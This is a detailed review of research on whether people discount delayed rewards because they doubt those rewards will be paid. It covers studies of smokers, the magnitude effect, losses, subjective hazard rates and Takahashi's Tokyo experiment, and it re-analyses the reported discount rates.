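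In *Laboratory and Self-Report Assessments of Impulsive Behavior in Adolescent Daily Smokers*, Reynolds, Patak and colleagues compared 25 adolescent daily smokers with 26 nonsmokers. The smokers discounted delayed rewards more steeply, but the two groups did not differ in how they valued rewards with stated odds. Together, the two studies suggest that these smokers were less confident of being paid, rather than unusually averse to risk.

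A study of adults did not replicate the finding about certainty. Białaszek and colleagues compared 29 students who smoked cigarettes, 30 who used e-cigarettes and 31 who had never smoked. The students made hypothetical choices about receiving 4,500 zlotys (about $900) after delays of one month to ten years. They also chose between certain and risky sums, and estimated their chance of obtaining the money at each delay. Both smokers and e-cigarette users discounted delayed money more steeply than those who had never smoked, but the three groups did not differ reliably in their estimates or in their choices between certain and risky sums.

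If delay matters only because it makes payment doubtful, groups that discount differently should also differ in how much they doubt payment or dislike risk. Białaszek and colleagues found neither difference, which is a problem for the strong form. But their groups were small. Smoking status accounted for about 4% of the variation in people's estimates of their chances of being paid, compared with 10% of the variation in discounting, and a larger study might have shown that the smaller effect was real. Białaszek and colleagues suggest that perceptions of risk may change between adolescence and adulthood. Half of their smokers were also light smokers, having no more than about five cigarettes a day.

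People who gave lower estimates of their chances of being paid discounted more steeply, both among those who had never smoked (correlation 0.50) and among cigarette smokers (0.45). There was almost no correlation among e-cigarette users (0.02). Białaszek and colleagues had not predicted this difference and advise caution about it. With about 30 people in each group, the difference is about as large as chance alone could plausibly produce.

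Steep discounting seems to come before smoking, at least in part. Dali, Poulton and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectories of delay discounting and smoking from adolescence to young adulthood*, followed 1,668 young people between the ages of 14 and 22. Steeper discounting predicted who would start smoking occasionally, but not who would go on to smoke daily. Nicotine is therefore unlikely to be the whole reason smokers discount steeply. Early experience of unreliable adults might contribute, but the study measured discounting with 27 choices about money, and choices alone can't show whether people doubt the money will arrive or are impatient to have it.

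### Larger sums seem more certain

People discount large delayed gains less steeply than small ones. This magnitude effect is one of the most reliable findings in the field, but it has no agreed explanation. The implicit-risk hypothesis could explain it if people think large sums are more likely to arrive than small ones.

Polish researchers tested this with two experiments, one on gains and one on losses. In the first, 71 students considered a gain of 100 zlotys (about $26) and 70 considered a gain of 20,000 zlotys (about $5,200). All the money was hypothetical. The students chose between immediate amounts and the full sum after delays of one month to 20 years. They then estimated, as a percentage, how certain they would be of getting the money after each delay. They also chose between guaranteed amounts and a chance of the full sum, ranging from 95% down to 5%.

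The researchers summarized all three sets of answers with the area under the curve. For the estimates of certainty, a larger area means more confidence. The average area for certainty was 0.45 for the large gain and 0.31 for the small one, so students thought the larger sum was more likely to come. The areas for delay discounting were similar, at 0.43 for the large gain and 0.31 for the small one.

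The researchers used a mediation analysis to split the magnitude effect into a part that operates through certainty and a remainder. Offering the larger sum raised the certainty area by 0.141. Among students considering the same sum, the discounting area was about 0.35 higher for each additional point of certainty area. Multiplying these two figures gives 0.049, the part of the effect that operates through certainty. The remainder was 0.074.

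Confidence therefore accounts for about 40% of the magnitude effect in this experiment. The researchers emphasized that the remainder was not statistically significant, and proposed that the magnitude effect may be a by-product of perceived risk. But the remainder was about 60% of the effect, and given its margin of error, its true value could be anywhere from slightly below zero to about 0.16. The analysis also assumes that doubt causes discounting, and the researchers acknowledge that discounting could instead cause doubt.

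Under the strong form of the hypothesis, the value of the money should fall exactly as fast as confidence in receiving it only if people value gambles at their expected value. The average areas show that the two fell at almost exactly the same rate, but these students did not value gambles that way, so the match does not support the strong form. Valuing every gamble in the experiment at its expected value would give an area of about 0.18 for probability discounting. The students averaged 0.29 with 100 zlotys and 0.13 with 20,000 zlotys, which means they were happy to gamble for the small sum but cautious with the large one.

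The choices between gambles give a value of h for each group, and the estimates of certainty give the expected hazard, k. Putting both into V = A/(1 + hkD) gives roughly the area that the strong form would predict for delay discounting.

| Outcome | Area for estimated certainty | Area for probability discounting | Area for delay discounting | Area for delay discounting predicted by the strong form |
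|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gain of 100 zlotys | 0.31 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.46 |
| Gain of 20,000 zlotys | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.43 | 0.35 |
| Loss of 100 zlotys | 0.44 | 0.29 | 0.61 | 0.61 |
| Loss of 20,000 zlotys | 0.41 | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.56 |

For gains, the prediction reverses the magnitude effect. If the students had treated delayed money as a gamble, their caution with large gambles would have outweighed their greater confidence that the large sum would arrive, and they would have discounted the large sum more steeply than the small one. The calculation treats each group as a single average person, so the exact figures are unreliable, but the predicted area for the small gain is far from the observed one, and the predicted direction of the effect is wrong.

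People may mind a delayed risk less than an immediate one, as Noussair and Wu reported in 2006. If so, the prediction for the large gain would be closer to the students' choices, but the prediction for the small gain would be even further from them.

The results fit the weak form better. Greater confidence that large sums will be paid may help explain why people are more willing to wait for them, but there must also be another reason.

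### Why losses matter

In the second experiment, another 145 students considered losing 100 or 20,000 zlotys. Delayed losses are a useful test of the hypothesis because someone who thinks a loss will probably never happen should be unwilling to pay much now to avoid it.

The students thought that losses became less likely with delay. They rated small and large losses as about equally likely, and the amount made no statistically significant difference to how steeply they discounted losses. This weakly supports the idea that the magnitude effect depends on perceived certainty. However, the difference in discounting narrowly missed significance (p = 0.06), and the students appeared to discount large losses more steeply than small ones at delays of 10 and 20 years.

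Individual students' answers are more of a problem for the idea that doubt explains discounting. Students who were more confident of receiving a gain discounted it less, but the correlation was weak for the small sum and moderate for the large one. For losses, the researchers found no systematic relationship between how likely students thought a loss was and how much they discounted it.

If delay makes an outcome matter less only by making it less likely, it should do so for losses as well as gains. The calculation in the table comes close to the average discounting of losses, particularly the small loss. But the strong form also implies that students who thought a loss unlikely would discount it more than those who expected it, and they did not reliably do so. The close match in the averages may therefore be a coincidence.

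The researchers suggest that dread may be responsible. Many people would rather get something unpleasant over with than spend months expecting it, and the strength of this wish may have little to do with how likely they think the event is. Differences in dread between people would then hide any effect of doubt. The procedure may have hidden that effect further, because students could not choose to lose more now to avoid a smaller loss later, which someone with strong dread might prefer.

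The lack of a relationship between doubt and discounting for losses suggests that doubt isn't the only cause of discounting, but it could still be one cause that other motives can outweigh. We also can't assume that evidence about delayed gains applies to debts, fines or medical treatment.

### Asking about the risk that remains

In *Subjective Hazard Rates Rationalize “Irrational” Temporal Preferences*, Luhmann and Bixter (2014) asked about the hazard, the risk still to come once something has lasted a while, instead of the chance of payment after a given delay. A person's estimate of the chance of payment after a year is a survival probability. Such estimates look very much like a discounting curve, so participants who have just stated how much they value a delayed reward can easily see how the two answers ought to match. Few people would know which hazard estimate goes with their discounting.

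Researchers gave 43 students six everyday scenarios, such as whether a place on a college course would still be open, whether a film would still be showing and whether a coupon would still be valid. For the college course, students first judged how likely it was that a place open now would still be open in one week, and then how likely this was if they knew it had already been open for 12 weeks. Each scenario came with a short, a medium and a long past period. The students answered by moving a cursor along a line from "Very Unlikely" to "Very Likely", and the researchers converted its position into a number between 0 and 1.

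The longer something had lasted, the more the students trusted it to continue. Their average answer was 0.44 when they knew nothing about the past, 0.48 after a short period of survival, 0.50 after a medium one and 0.53 after a long one. The difference between short and medium was not statistically significant.

These answers are what we would expect from people who discount hyperbolically because of risk. They fit Sozou's model of an unknown, constant hazard as well as they fit a hazard that really falls with time. The rise is also small, at nine points out of a hundred over the whole range. Because the scale has no numbers, it is hard to know whether an answer near the middle means an even chance or "I don't know".

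#### Comparing the judgments with discounting

Luhmann and Bixter then checked whether students who expected risk to fall quickly also had more hyperbolic discounting curves. They reconstructed a survival curve for each student and scenario by multiplying the answers together. With the average answers, the chance of surviving the first period is 0.44, the chance of surviving the first two is 0.44 × 0.48 = 0.21, and the chances of surviving three and four are 0.11 and 0.06.

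The students also filled in 12 amounts that would make an earlier reward as attractive as a later one, such as the sum today that would equal $30 in six months. Luhmann and Bixter fitted the same formula to these answers and to the survival curves:

S(D) = 1/(1 + θkD)^(1/θ)

This is the gamma formula from Halevy's work with θ in place of 1/n, so a larger θ means a more hyperbolic curve. The curve initially falls at rate k. Each student had one θ and k for discounting and another pair for each scenario.

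Students whose survival curves were more hyperbolic also tended to have more hyperbolic discounting curves. The rank correlation between their discounting θ and the median θ of their six scenarios was 0.37. Luhmann and Bixter found no significant relationship for k, meaning that students who thought places, films and coupons disappear quickly did not tend to discount money more steeply.

The second result counts against the hypothesis, whose most obvious prediction is that people who see more risk discount more. Luhmann and Bixter suggest that people have a general belief about how risk changes over time, but that their beliefs about how much risk there is depend on the setting. This seems reasonable, since what happens to a sale at Macy's has little bearing on whether a psychologist will send a payment. But their evidence for the distinction is thin, because the average correlations between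 scenarios, 0.22 for θ and 0.15 for k, are both low and not far apart.

Luhmann and Bixter conclude that their results support implicit risk as "a prime factor" in discounting. A correlation of 0.37 from 42 usable participants is too weak to support that conclusion, because it leaves most of the variation in the shape of people's discount curves unexplained. It does support the narrower point that people who discount less steeply as delays lengthen may have a reason to do so.

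Luhmann and Bixter also use their findings to reverse the argument that a trader could exploit a hyperbolic discounter. They argue that if hazards really do fall with time, the hyperbolic discounter has the more accurate view and can profit from a trader who discounts exponentially. But the experiment measured only what students believed, so it doesn't show whether hazards actually fall.

### Can the ratings be trusted?

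Asking people how certain they are of being paid may create the doubt it is supposed to measure. Few people would spontaneously wonder whether a laboratory will pay them $10 next month, but they may look for reasons to doubt it when they are asked repeatedly how sure they are. In the Polish experiments, all seven delays appeared on one page, and it would have seemed odd to give the same answer for one month and 20 years. The wording was also confusing, because students had to say how certain they would be of getting the money if they "were to receive" it, and the literal answer is 100%.

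Downey and colleagues tried to make their question more neutral. They told participants they were interested in the different ways people could interpret the earlier choices, and asked them for their own interpretation. Certainty still fell as the delay grew, but this study also listed the delays in order on a single page.

A leading question cannot easily explain every pattern in the answers. Each student in the Polish experiments saw only one amount, so none could have guessed that the researchers expected more confidence about 20,000 zlotys than about 100. In Luhmann and Bixter's study, students were under the most pressure to give a particular answer when they reached the second question in each pair, because it added a fact they would naturally take to be relevant. But the short, medium and long versions came in separate blocks, which would have made it harder for students to produce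 a consistent trend on purpose.

Another difficulty is that participants have to imagine having chosen the delayed reward. Downey and colleagues asked people to assume they had really chosen a delayed $1,000 and to say how certain they would be of receiving it. Someone who has just turned down the $1,000 because they distrust the offer must imagine accepting it, and may answer as a more trusting person would. Others may exaggerate their doubts to justify having turned it down. It is hard to avoid asking people to imagine this choice, because they can receive the delayed reward only if they choose it. The wording was the same at every delay, so it is unlikely to explain on its own why certainty falls as the delay grows, but it could distort the correlation between certainty and discounting.

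The order of the tasks causes a similar problem. Patak and Reynolds, Białaszek and colleagues and the Polish experiments on amounts all asked about certainty after the choices. Participants may have based their ratings on those choices, reasoning that they must have doubted the later money if they preferred to take less now. Luhmann and Bixter are especially critical of the questionnaire used by Takahashi and colleagues, which told people to consider their earlier valuations when they estimated the probabilities. That instruction alone could produce a correlation between the two answers.

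People may simply have copied the pattern of their choices into their certainty ratings. One way to test this is to check whether the order of the tasks matters, as Jiang and Dai later did. The experiment on losses also provides some evidence against copying. Those students rated certainty straight after making their choices, on a very similar form, but their ratings were not related to their choices, as they should have been if people were copying. The Polish researchers nevertheless accept that the similarity of their tasks may have produced some of the similarity in the answers.

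Wishful thinking could also affect the ratings. People sometimes judge an outcome to be more likely because they want it, which is called desirability bias. The students might have been more confident of receiving 20,000 zlotys than 100 because they hoped for the larger sum, rather than because they had considered the risk. The researchers looked for the same bias in the losses, where it should have led students to rate a small loss as more likely than a large one. The ratings leaned slightly that way, with areas of 0.44 and 0.41, but the difference was far from statistically significant. The bias may still have affected the ratings of gains, because students had something to hope for.

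Even an accurate rating would not show that doubt causes discounting. Downey and colleagues note that past experience with uncertain outcomes could affect both doubt and discounting. Someone who grew up with little money may have learned to expect broken promises, but may take the immediate reward because they have had urgent uses for cash.

In *Evidence for Implicit Risk*, Bixter and Luhmann tried to detect doubt without asking people about it. Their two experiments changed the order in which people learned about delay and risk. As Luhmann and Bixter describe the method, some participants first chose between $16 now and, for example, $44 in 12 days. They then chose again after learning that the $44 had only an 85% chance of arriving. Others learned about the 85% chance first and the delay second. By the second choice, both groups were considering the same offer.

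Participants who learned about the delay before the risk were more likely to accept the risky, delayed $44, and they decided faster. Luhmann and Bixter's explanation is that thinking about a delay brings risk to mind, so a stated risk is less of a surprise, whereas thinking about risk does not bring delay to mind in the same way. The desire to be consistent could also explain the result. If a 12-day wait put fewer people off than a 15% chance of getting nothing, more of those who heard about the delay first would have initially chosen the $44, and they could then have repeated their choice quickly without thinking about risk.

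## Takahashi's test of whether falling confidence explains discounting

Researchers need to know people's doubts about a delayed payment as probabilities to judge whether those doubts are large enough to explain how much people discount it. In 2007, Takahashi and colleagues asked students in Tokyo to express their doubts as percentages, and measured how the same students valued delayed money and risky money. They concluded that doubt is related to discounting but does not account for it. They may be right, but they relied on the absence of a correlation that would probably have been absent even if doubt fully explained discounting. The individual results in their paper also show that many students expressed more doubt than their own choices seem to allow, which is a separate difficulty.

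### The experiment

Takahashi and colleagues recruited 31 students at the University of Tokyo, 13 men and 18 women with an average age of 19, and excluded anyone who had ever smoked or misused drugs. The students first chose between 1,000 yen (then worth less than $10) after a delay and a smaller amount immediately. The money was hypothetical. Each delay had its own page of 40 choices, and the delays always went from shortest to longest: one week, two weeks, one month, six months, one year, five years and 25 years.

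Next, the students chose between a smaller amount for certain and a chance of winning 1,000 yen. The chance was 95% on the first page, then 90%, 70%, 50%, 30%, 10% and 5% on the following pages.

At the end, students had to imagine that they had chosen the delayed money and say, as a percentage, how sure they were that they would "actually get that money" after each of the seven delays. Takahashi and colleagues adapted this question from Patak and Reynolds, who had asked for a rating from 1 to 10. Such ratings are hard to put into a formula, because someone whose rating falls from 8 to 4 does not necessarily think the chance has halved.

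The students deliberately were not asked to estimate their chances of being paid until after they had considered the gambles. Estimating first might have led them to connect delay with risk, which could have affected their choices. The drawback, which Luhmann and Bixter criticized, is that the students gave their percentages with their earlier choices in mind.

On average, the students put the chance of payment after a year at about 60%. They were more confident than the adolescents in the earlier American study, who rated a $10 payment a year away at less than 4 out of 10. Takahashi and colleagues suggest that the adolescents may have been allowing for the chance that a given choice would not be the one paid out. People may also trust imaginary money more than real money.

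### Four rates

Takahashi and colleagues estimated four rates for each student from the answers. In the formulas below, SP is the perceived probability of receipt, and O_sp is the perceived odds against receipt, (1 - SP)/SP.

| Rate | What it measures | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| k_d | How steeply value falls with delay | V = A/(1 + k_d D) |
| k_p | How steeply value falls with the stated odds against winning | V = A/(1 + k_p O) |
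| k_sp | How quickly the perceived chance of payment falls with delay | SP = 1/(1 + k_sp D) |
| k_spd | How steeply the value of delayed money falls with the perceived odds against payment | V = A/(1 + k_spd O_sp) |

The first two are the ordinary discount rates for delay and risk, so k_p is the same as h in the probability-discounting formula. In Sozou's model, k_sp is the average hazard a person expects.

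The fourth rate, k_spd, measures how much a student discounts a payment for a given amount of doubt about whether it will arrive. Suppose a student thinks a payment of 1,000 yen due in a year has a 50% chance of arriving, so the perceived odds against it are 1. If they value the payment at 500 yen, their k_spd is 1, and if they value it at 800 yen, it is 0.25. The study estimated k_spd from all seven delays.

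### Confidence falls along a hyperbola

Sozou's theory requires confidence to fall hyperbolically, and nobody had tested this directly. Takahashi and colleagues compared the hyperbola with an exponential curve using the AICc, which is lower when a curve fits better. For the group's median estimates of the chance of payment, the hyperbola scored -14.37 and the exponential -6.7. Because each curve had one fitted rate and seven data points, this gap means the hyperbola's squared errors were about a third as large as the exponential's. The hyperbola also fitted better for choices about delay (86.49 against 92.33) and about stated odds (82.33 against 90.59).

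The hyperbola also fit better than an exponential curve when Takahashi and colleagues analyzed each student's answers separately. Combining students whose confidence falls exponentially at different rates could therefore be only part of the reason the group's curve looks hyperbolic.

The test included very long delays, which made it hard for the exponential curve to fit the answers well. A constant risk that leaves a 60% chance of payment after one year leaves about 8% after five years and three in a million after 25. So any student who wrote even a few per cent for 25 years, perhaps because zero seemed too definite, gave an answer closer to the hyperbola. The result is good evidence that people do not assume a constant risk over decades, but weaker evidence about delays of weeks or months, over which the two curves are almost the same.

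In a later experiment, reported in *The Q-Exponential Decay of Subjective Probability for Future Reward*, Takahashi, Tokuda and colleagues (2014) found a smaller advantage for the hyperbola. With delays in ordinary time, the hyperbola scored 64.3 and the exponential 67.5 on a similar measure of fit, where lower is better. A more flexible formula, with a second parameter that controls how hyperbolic the curve is, scored 23.2. The researchers concluded that confidence falls hyperbolically because people perceive long delays as compressed.

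The researchers then replaced each delay with how long it felt, which a logarithmic function described best. On this measure, the exponential scored 57.0 and the hyperbola 58.6, a difference too small to favour either. This is roughly what one would expect if people believed in a constant risk and applied it to perceived time. But the flexible formula scored 37.3, a far better fit than either. The results in *The Q-Exponential Decay of Subjective Probability for Future Reward* therefore suggest that time perception explains some but not all of the curve's shape.

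### The correlations

The 2007 study also tested whether students who doubted more discounted more. The correlations below use students' ranks because a few students had extreme rates. The number of students varies because the paper lists no k_d for one student and no k_sp for three others.

| Rates compared | Correlation | Students | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| k_d and k_sp (delay discounting and doubt) | 0.467 | 26 | 0.016 |
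| k_d and k_p (delay discounting and dislike of risk) | 0.20 | 29 | 0.30 |
| k_sp and k_p (doubt and dislike of risk) | -0.01 | 27 | 0.98 |

Students whose confidence fell faster tended to discount more steeply. The sample was small, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.1 to 0.7. Students who disliked risk more showed no sign of expecting more of it, which supports the decision to measure the two separately.

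Takahashi and colleagues based their main conclusion on k_spd. They reasoned that if people discount delayed money only because they dislike the uncertainty that comes with delay, the students who discounted most steeply should also react most strongly to perceived uncertainty. They therefore expected k_spd to rise with k_d, but found no significant correlation between k_spd and either k_d or k_p.

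They proposed that delay separately makes people impatient and less sure of being paid. If so, people who discount steeply may simply dislike waiting, without being unusually cautious. Doubt and discounting could be correlated because both depend on how long the delay feels.

### Why the missing correlation proves little

Takahashi and colleagues did not report the calculations that follow, which use the individual rates in their published table. When confidence falls hyperbolically, the perceived odds against payment are k_sp D. Putting them into the formula for k_spd gives the ordinary hyperbolic discounting formula, with

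k_d = k_spd × k_sp

A student's discount rate is therefore their rate of doubt multiplied by the weight they give to doubt. This is exact if both curves fit perfectly, and approximate otherwise.

Sozou assumed that people value a delayed reward at its expected value, which means that k_spd is 1 for everyone. If Sozou were exactly right, k_spd would not vary between people, so it would be uncorrelated with k_d, as Takahashi and colleagues found.

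They tested the version of the theory that allows for different attitudes to risk, in which each student's k_spd should equal their k_p. In this version, k_spd could still correlate with k_d, but the correlation should be weak, because k_d also depends on k_sp, and students differed much more in their doubts than in their attitudes to risk. Among the 26 students with a full set of rates, k_sp ranged from 0.000002 to 0.31 per day, while k_p was between 0.35 and 3.5 for all but two.

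If each of these students had the discount rate that the theory predicts, k_p × k_sp, the correlation between k_spd and k_d would be only 0.15. With 26 students, a correlation has to reach about 0.39 to be statistically significant, so the study would probably have found no significant correlation even if the theory were true of every student. The same is true of the correlation between k_d and k_p, which was 0.20, close to the 0.15 that the theory predicts.

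A strong correlation would not have been good evidence for the theory either, because anything that lowers the value of delayed money raises k_spd, including impatience. If a student trusts the payer completely but hates waiting, their low valuations will look like an extreme reaction to a very small doubt. Impatient students would therefore have both a high k_d and a high k_spd. Takahashi and colleagues accept this later in their paper, where they treat the amount by which k_spd exceeds k_p as a measure of impatience. On that interpretation, the missing correlation does not support the idea that steep discounters are impatient.

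Other correlations are better tests of the strong form. If every student's k_d had been exactly k_p × k_sp, the correlation between doubt and discounting would have been 0.94, about twice the one the study found. Taking attitudes to risk into account should also have improved the prediction of how much each student discounts, but it barely did. In the published figures, k_d has a correlation of 0.46 with k_sp alone and 0.49 with k_p × k_sp. (The first figure differs slightly from the reported 0.467, probably because of rounding.)

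Finally, k_spd and k_p should have been equal for each student. If k_spd is estimated as k_d divided by k_sp, its correlation with k_p is 0.34, just short of significance. All these figures count against the strong form, but not decisively, because errors in measuring the rates would weaken the correlations even if the strong form were true.

### More doubt than discounting

The size of the students' doubts is more surprising than the correlations. The paper gives group rates of 0.000489 per day for k_d and 0.001395 for k_sp, and the table below shows the resulting curves.

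| Delay | Value of the delayed 1,000 yen | Perceived chance of payment |
|---|---|---|
| 1 week | 997 yen | 99% |
| 1 month | 986 yen | 96% |
| 6 months | 918 yen | 80% |
| 1 year | 849 yen | 66% |
| 5 years | 528 yen | 28% |
| 25 years | 183 yen | 7% |

At every delay, the students valued the money more highly than their own estimates of the chance of payment would justify. The group's k_p was 1.017, so they valued ordinary gambles at close to their expected value. They would have accepted about 659 yen for a 66% chance of 1,000 yen, which is roughly the chance they gave of being paid after a year, but they valued 1,000 yen in a year at 849 yen. Their perceived chance of payment fell to half in about two years, while the value of the money took more than five and a half years to halve.

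The paper calls these group rates medians, but they differ from the medians of the individual rates and probably come from curves fitted to the group's median answers. The gap is larger with the individual medians, which imply that a payment due in a year is valued at 82% of its amount and thought 55% likely to arrive.

The students discounted less than a person with the same doubts and no impatience would have. Neither form of the implicit-risk hypothesis predicts this. The strong form predicts that they would discount exactly as much as their doubts implied, and the weak form predicts that they would discount more, because impatience would lower the value further. Doubts of this size are more than enough to explain the discounting, but that hardly supports the hypothesis if the students did not act on their doubts.

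#### Individual students

The gap is less consistent among individuals. Sixteen of the 26 students discounted less than their stated doubts would imply if they valued gambles at their expected value, and ten discounted more. If students were equally likely to fall on either side, a split at least this uneven would happen about a third of the time. The median k_spd, estimated as k_d divided by k_sp, is about 0.35.

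The strong form predicts individual discount rates badly. Only four of the 26 students had a k_d within a factor of two of the predicted k_p × k_sp. Nine were out by more than a factor of ten, with three discounting more than predicted and six discounting less. The fitted curves for five students illustrate the range.

| Student's number in the paper | Value of 1,000 yen due in a year | Perceived chance of payment | Value of an immediate gamble with that chance |
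|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 72 yen | 9% | 59 yen |
| 18 | 747 yen | 81% | 809 yen |
| 10 | 115 yen | 98% | 970 yen |
| 15 | 1,000 yen | 81% | 878 yen |
| 23 | 924 yen | 1% | Less than 1 yen |

Students 12 and 18 fit the strong form well. Student 12 discounted very steeply and had very little confidence of being paid. Anyone who saw only the choices might have called this student impulsive. Student 10 discounted almost as steeply but was nearly certain of being paid, which is what we would expect of someone who simply dislikes waiting.

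Student 23's answers are the hardest to explain. This student was so extremely cautious that they would have accepted about 39 yen in place of an even chance of 1,000 yen. Yet they valued 1,000 yen due in a week at 998 yen, while putting the chance of receiving it at about 39%. They cannot have been using that percentage when they made their choices.

### Why the students' doubts may be too large

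The question itself may have created doubts, and the students also had little to base an answer on. The money was hypothetical, so there was no payer whose record they could consider, and a student asked about a payment in five years may have thought about how uncertain life is in general. If so, the percentages could be too low for everyone but still rank students by how doubtful they are, as the correlation with discounting suggests.

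Students may also have set their doubts aside while choosing. The instructions told them to choose as if the money were real, and some may have taken this to mean that they would get whatever they chose. Student 15 valued 1,000 yen in 25 years at almost the full amount, but put the chance of receiving it at about 15%. This makes sense if the student assumed during the choices that the money would arrive, and questioned this only afterwards.

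Takahashi and colleagues defend their use of hypothetical money by arguing that people discount real and hypothetical money similarly. That supports their measurements of k_d, but it doesn't show that people have similar doubts about real and hypothetical payments, or that they rely on those doubts equally when they choose.

A more substantial possibility is that the students minded a delayed risk less than an immediate one, as Noussair and Wu found people do. A student might believe that a payment has a 66% chance of arriving and still value it above a 66% chance in a lottery today. This would explain why k_spd was usually lower than k_p even if the students did not exaggerate. It would also undermine the strong form, which allows no difference between delayed and immediate risks.

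Some of the disagreement is surely noise. Each rate comes from one curve fitted to seven answers, and a small error matters a lot when a student has almost no doubt. Student 25 had a k_sp of 0.000002, which means a 98% chance of payment even after 25 years. Dividing by such a small number gives a k_spd of 85, and a slightly different answer could have halved or doubled it. Random errors like this can explain the scatter in the results, but they should not by themselves push the typical student's result towards too much doubt.

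Three students have no k_sp, perhaps because they answered 100% for every delay and so had no falling curve to fit. If so, they belong with the students who discounted more than their doubts imply, because they all discounted to some extent. The split would then be 16 to 13, which is close to even.

#### A sample with the opposite pattern

American adults showed the reverse pattern in the study by Downey and colleagues. Among those given the standard instructions, confidence fell at an average rate which implies that a $1,000 payment would seem 50% likely to arrive after a delay of about seven years. But in the sample as a whole, $1,000 typically lost half its value with a delay of about two months. So little doubt can explain only a small part of the discounting, unless people are extraordinarily averse to risk.

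| | Tokyo students, 1,000 yen | American adults, $1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Delay at which payment seems 50% likely | About 2 years | About 7 years |
| Delay at which the money loses half its value | About 5.6 years | About 2 months |

The Americans had more confidence in the payment but discounted it much more steeply. This is especially surprising because people usually discount larger sums less steeply (the magnitude effect), and the Americans were considering the larger sum. The samples differed in age and nationality, and the Tokyo students worked through lists of amounts at fixed delays, while the Americans always chose between $500 now and $1,000 later, with only the delay changing. Any of these differences could affect the discount rate. A comparison between stated doubt and measured discounting is therefore only as reliable as the task used to measure the discount rate, and we should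 be wary of concluding from the Tokyo figures that people in general doubt more than they discount.

### Can researchers subtract the doubt?

Takahashi and colleagues proposed k_spd - k_p as a measure of impatience that excludes doubt. They reasoned that k_spd reflects both delay and uncertainty, whereas k_p reflects only uncertainty, so the difference should be pure time preference. A positive score would mean that a person is impatient. They recommended the measure for research on people with addictions and attention-deficit/hyperactivity disorder. They also thought it could help with brain imaging, since the brain areas that respond to immediate rewards might be responding to the greater certainty of those rewards.

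For the Tokyo group, the measure is about 0.35 - 1.02 = -0.67. It is negative for 17 of the 26 students if k_spd is again estimated as k_d divided by k_sp. Taken literally, this means that most of them would prefer to receive money later for its own sake. Much more likely, their percentages overstated the doubts they acted on, or they minded risk less when it was delayed.

The measure has another problem, which would remain even if the percentages were accurate. Suppose impatience adds r to a person's discount rate, so that k_d = k_p k_sp + r. Dividing by k_sp gives k_spd = k_p + r/k_sp, and the proposed score is therefore

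k_spd - k_p = r/k_sp

This score is a person's impatience divided by their doubt that the reward will arrive, so two equally impatient people can score differently. If both have an r of 0.001 per day and a k_p of 1, but one expects a hazard of 0.01 per day and the other expects 0.0001, the first scores 0.1 and the second scores 10. Under this simple assumption, differences in perceived probability still affect the score, although Takahashi and colleagues believed that their method removed this effect.

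The error could be serious in the research they had in mind. If adolescent smokers were more doubtful than nonsmokers but equally impatient, the smokers would get lower scores, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that they were more patient.

A better measure would be k_d - k_p k_sp, which equals r under the same assumption and is a rate per day, like an ordinary discount rate. The two people in the example would then both score 0.001. Student 10 would score 0.021 per day, almost all of that student's discount rate. But the same 17 students would still have negative scores, because changing the formula doesn't correct the percentages that go into it.

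## Whether people who dislike risk also dislike delay

Takahashi and colleagues asked students how likely they thought they were to receive a delayed payment. Most researchers who have tested the implicit-risk hypothesis have instead correlated how steeply people discount delayed rewards with how steeply they discount risky ones. If people treat a delayed reward as a gamble, those who dislike gambles should also dislike waiting. They tend to, but the correlation is weak. Some psychologists conclude that delay and risk work through separate processes. However, the correlation could also be weak because people differ much more in how far they trust a promise than in how much they dislike risk.

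### What each theory predicts

In the strong form of the hypothesis, a person's discount rate for delay, k, equals the hazard they expect multiplied by their discount rate for risk, h. People with a high h should therefore tend to have a high k. Johnson and colleagues argue that the correlation should be strong if a single process produces choices about both delay and risk, although nobody has specified the theory well enough to say how strong.

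In 1986, Howard Rachlin and colleagues reversed the explanation, proposing that people dislike unlikely rewards because they expect to wait longer for them. Johnson and colleagues call this theory "risk-as-delay". Bloomfield (2004), in *The Effect of Temporal Delay on the Interpretation of Probability*, describes how to convert a probability into a wait by estimating how many plays it takes to win, then adding up the time between them.

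The average number of losses before the first win is O, the odds against winning. If the plays are c days apart, the average wait is cO days. Putting that wait into the hyperbolic formula for delay gives

V = A/(1 + kcO)

This is the probability-discounting formula with h = kc. If everyone imagines the same interval between plays, someone who discounts delay twice as steeply as another person should also discount risk twice as steeply. The risk-as-delay theory also predicts a strong positive correlation, so we cannot use the correlation to tell which of the two theories is right.

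However, the formula requires an implausibly long interval between gambles. The interval equals h/k, which is about 2,080 days for the group rates of Takahashi's students, so they would have to imagine playing a gamble once every five or six years. People may still have learned to dislike long odds because unlikely rewards usually take a long time to come, but they can't be converting odds into waits in this literal way.

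A general trait of impulsivity would produce the opposite correlation, with people who have a high k tending to have a low h. Green and Myerson (2013) explain in *How many impulsivities?* that steep discounting of delayed rewards looks impulsive because it neglects long-term welfare, and shallow discounting of risky rewards looks impulsive because it takes too little account of risk. An impulsive person would take $50 today over $100 in six months, and would also bet a guaranteed $50 on a long shot.

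### The size of the correlation

Johnson and colleagues looked for every published correlation between the two kinds of discounting. They found 26 studies from 1999 to 2015, with 32 separate estimates ranging from -0.36 to 0.75. Some of that range is due to chance, since more than half of the samples had fewer than 60 people and five had only 19. But Johnson and colleagues estimate that about 75% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies.

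The average correlation between the two kinds of discounting was 0.25, with a 95% interval from 0.18 to 0.37. Other ways of weighting the studies gave averages between 0.21 and 0.27. At 0.25, the two share only about 6% of their variation. Johnson and colleagues found no clear sign that weak results had gone unpublished. If some had, the true correlation would be lower.

The average correlation is positive, which is evidence against a trait that makes people both impatient and fond of gambling. Johnson and colleagues caution that research on impulsivity often uses "risk" to mean a chance of harm, as in drunk driving or unprotected sex. In most of these laboratory gambles, the worst outcome is winning nothing. Impulsivity may also make some people both impatient and tolerant of risk, which would lower the correlation.

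The way researchers asked their questions made a large difference to the results.

| Type of study | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| Delay and risk questions mixed together | 0.49 |
| Delay and risk questions kept separate | 0.21 |
| Real rewards for at least some choices | 0.43 |
| Hypothetical rewards only | 0.19 |
| Real rewards, with the questions kept separate | 0.29 |

Johnson and colleagues suspect that mixing the questions inflates the correlation. The two kinds of question look almost identical, so participants may apply the same rule to both or not notice which kind they are answering. Real rewards seem to matter much less than the table suggests, because four of the five studies that mixed the questions also used real rewards. The correlation was also weaker in older samples, but the evidence became marginal once Johnson and colleagues removed two influential studies.

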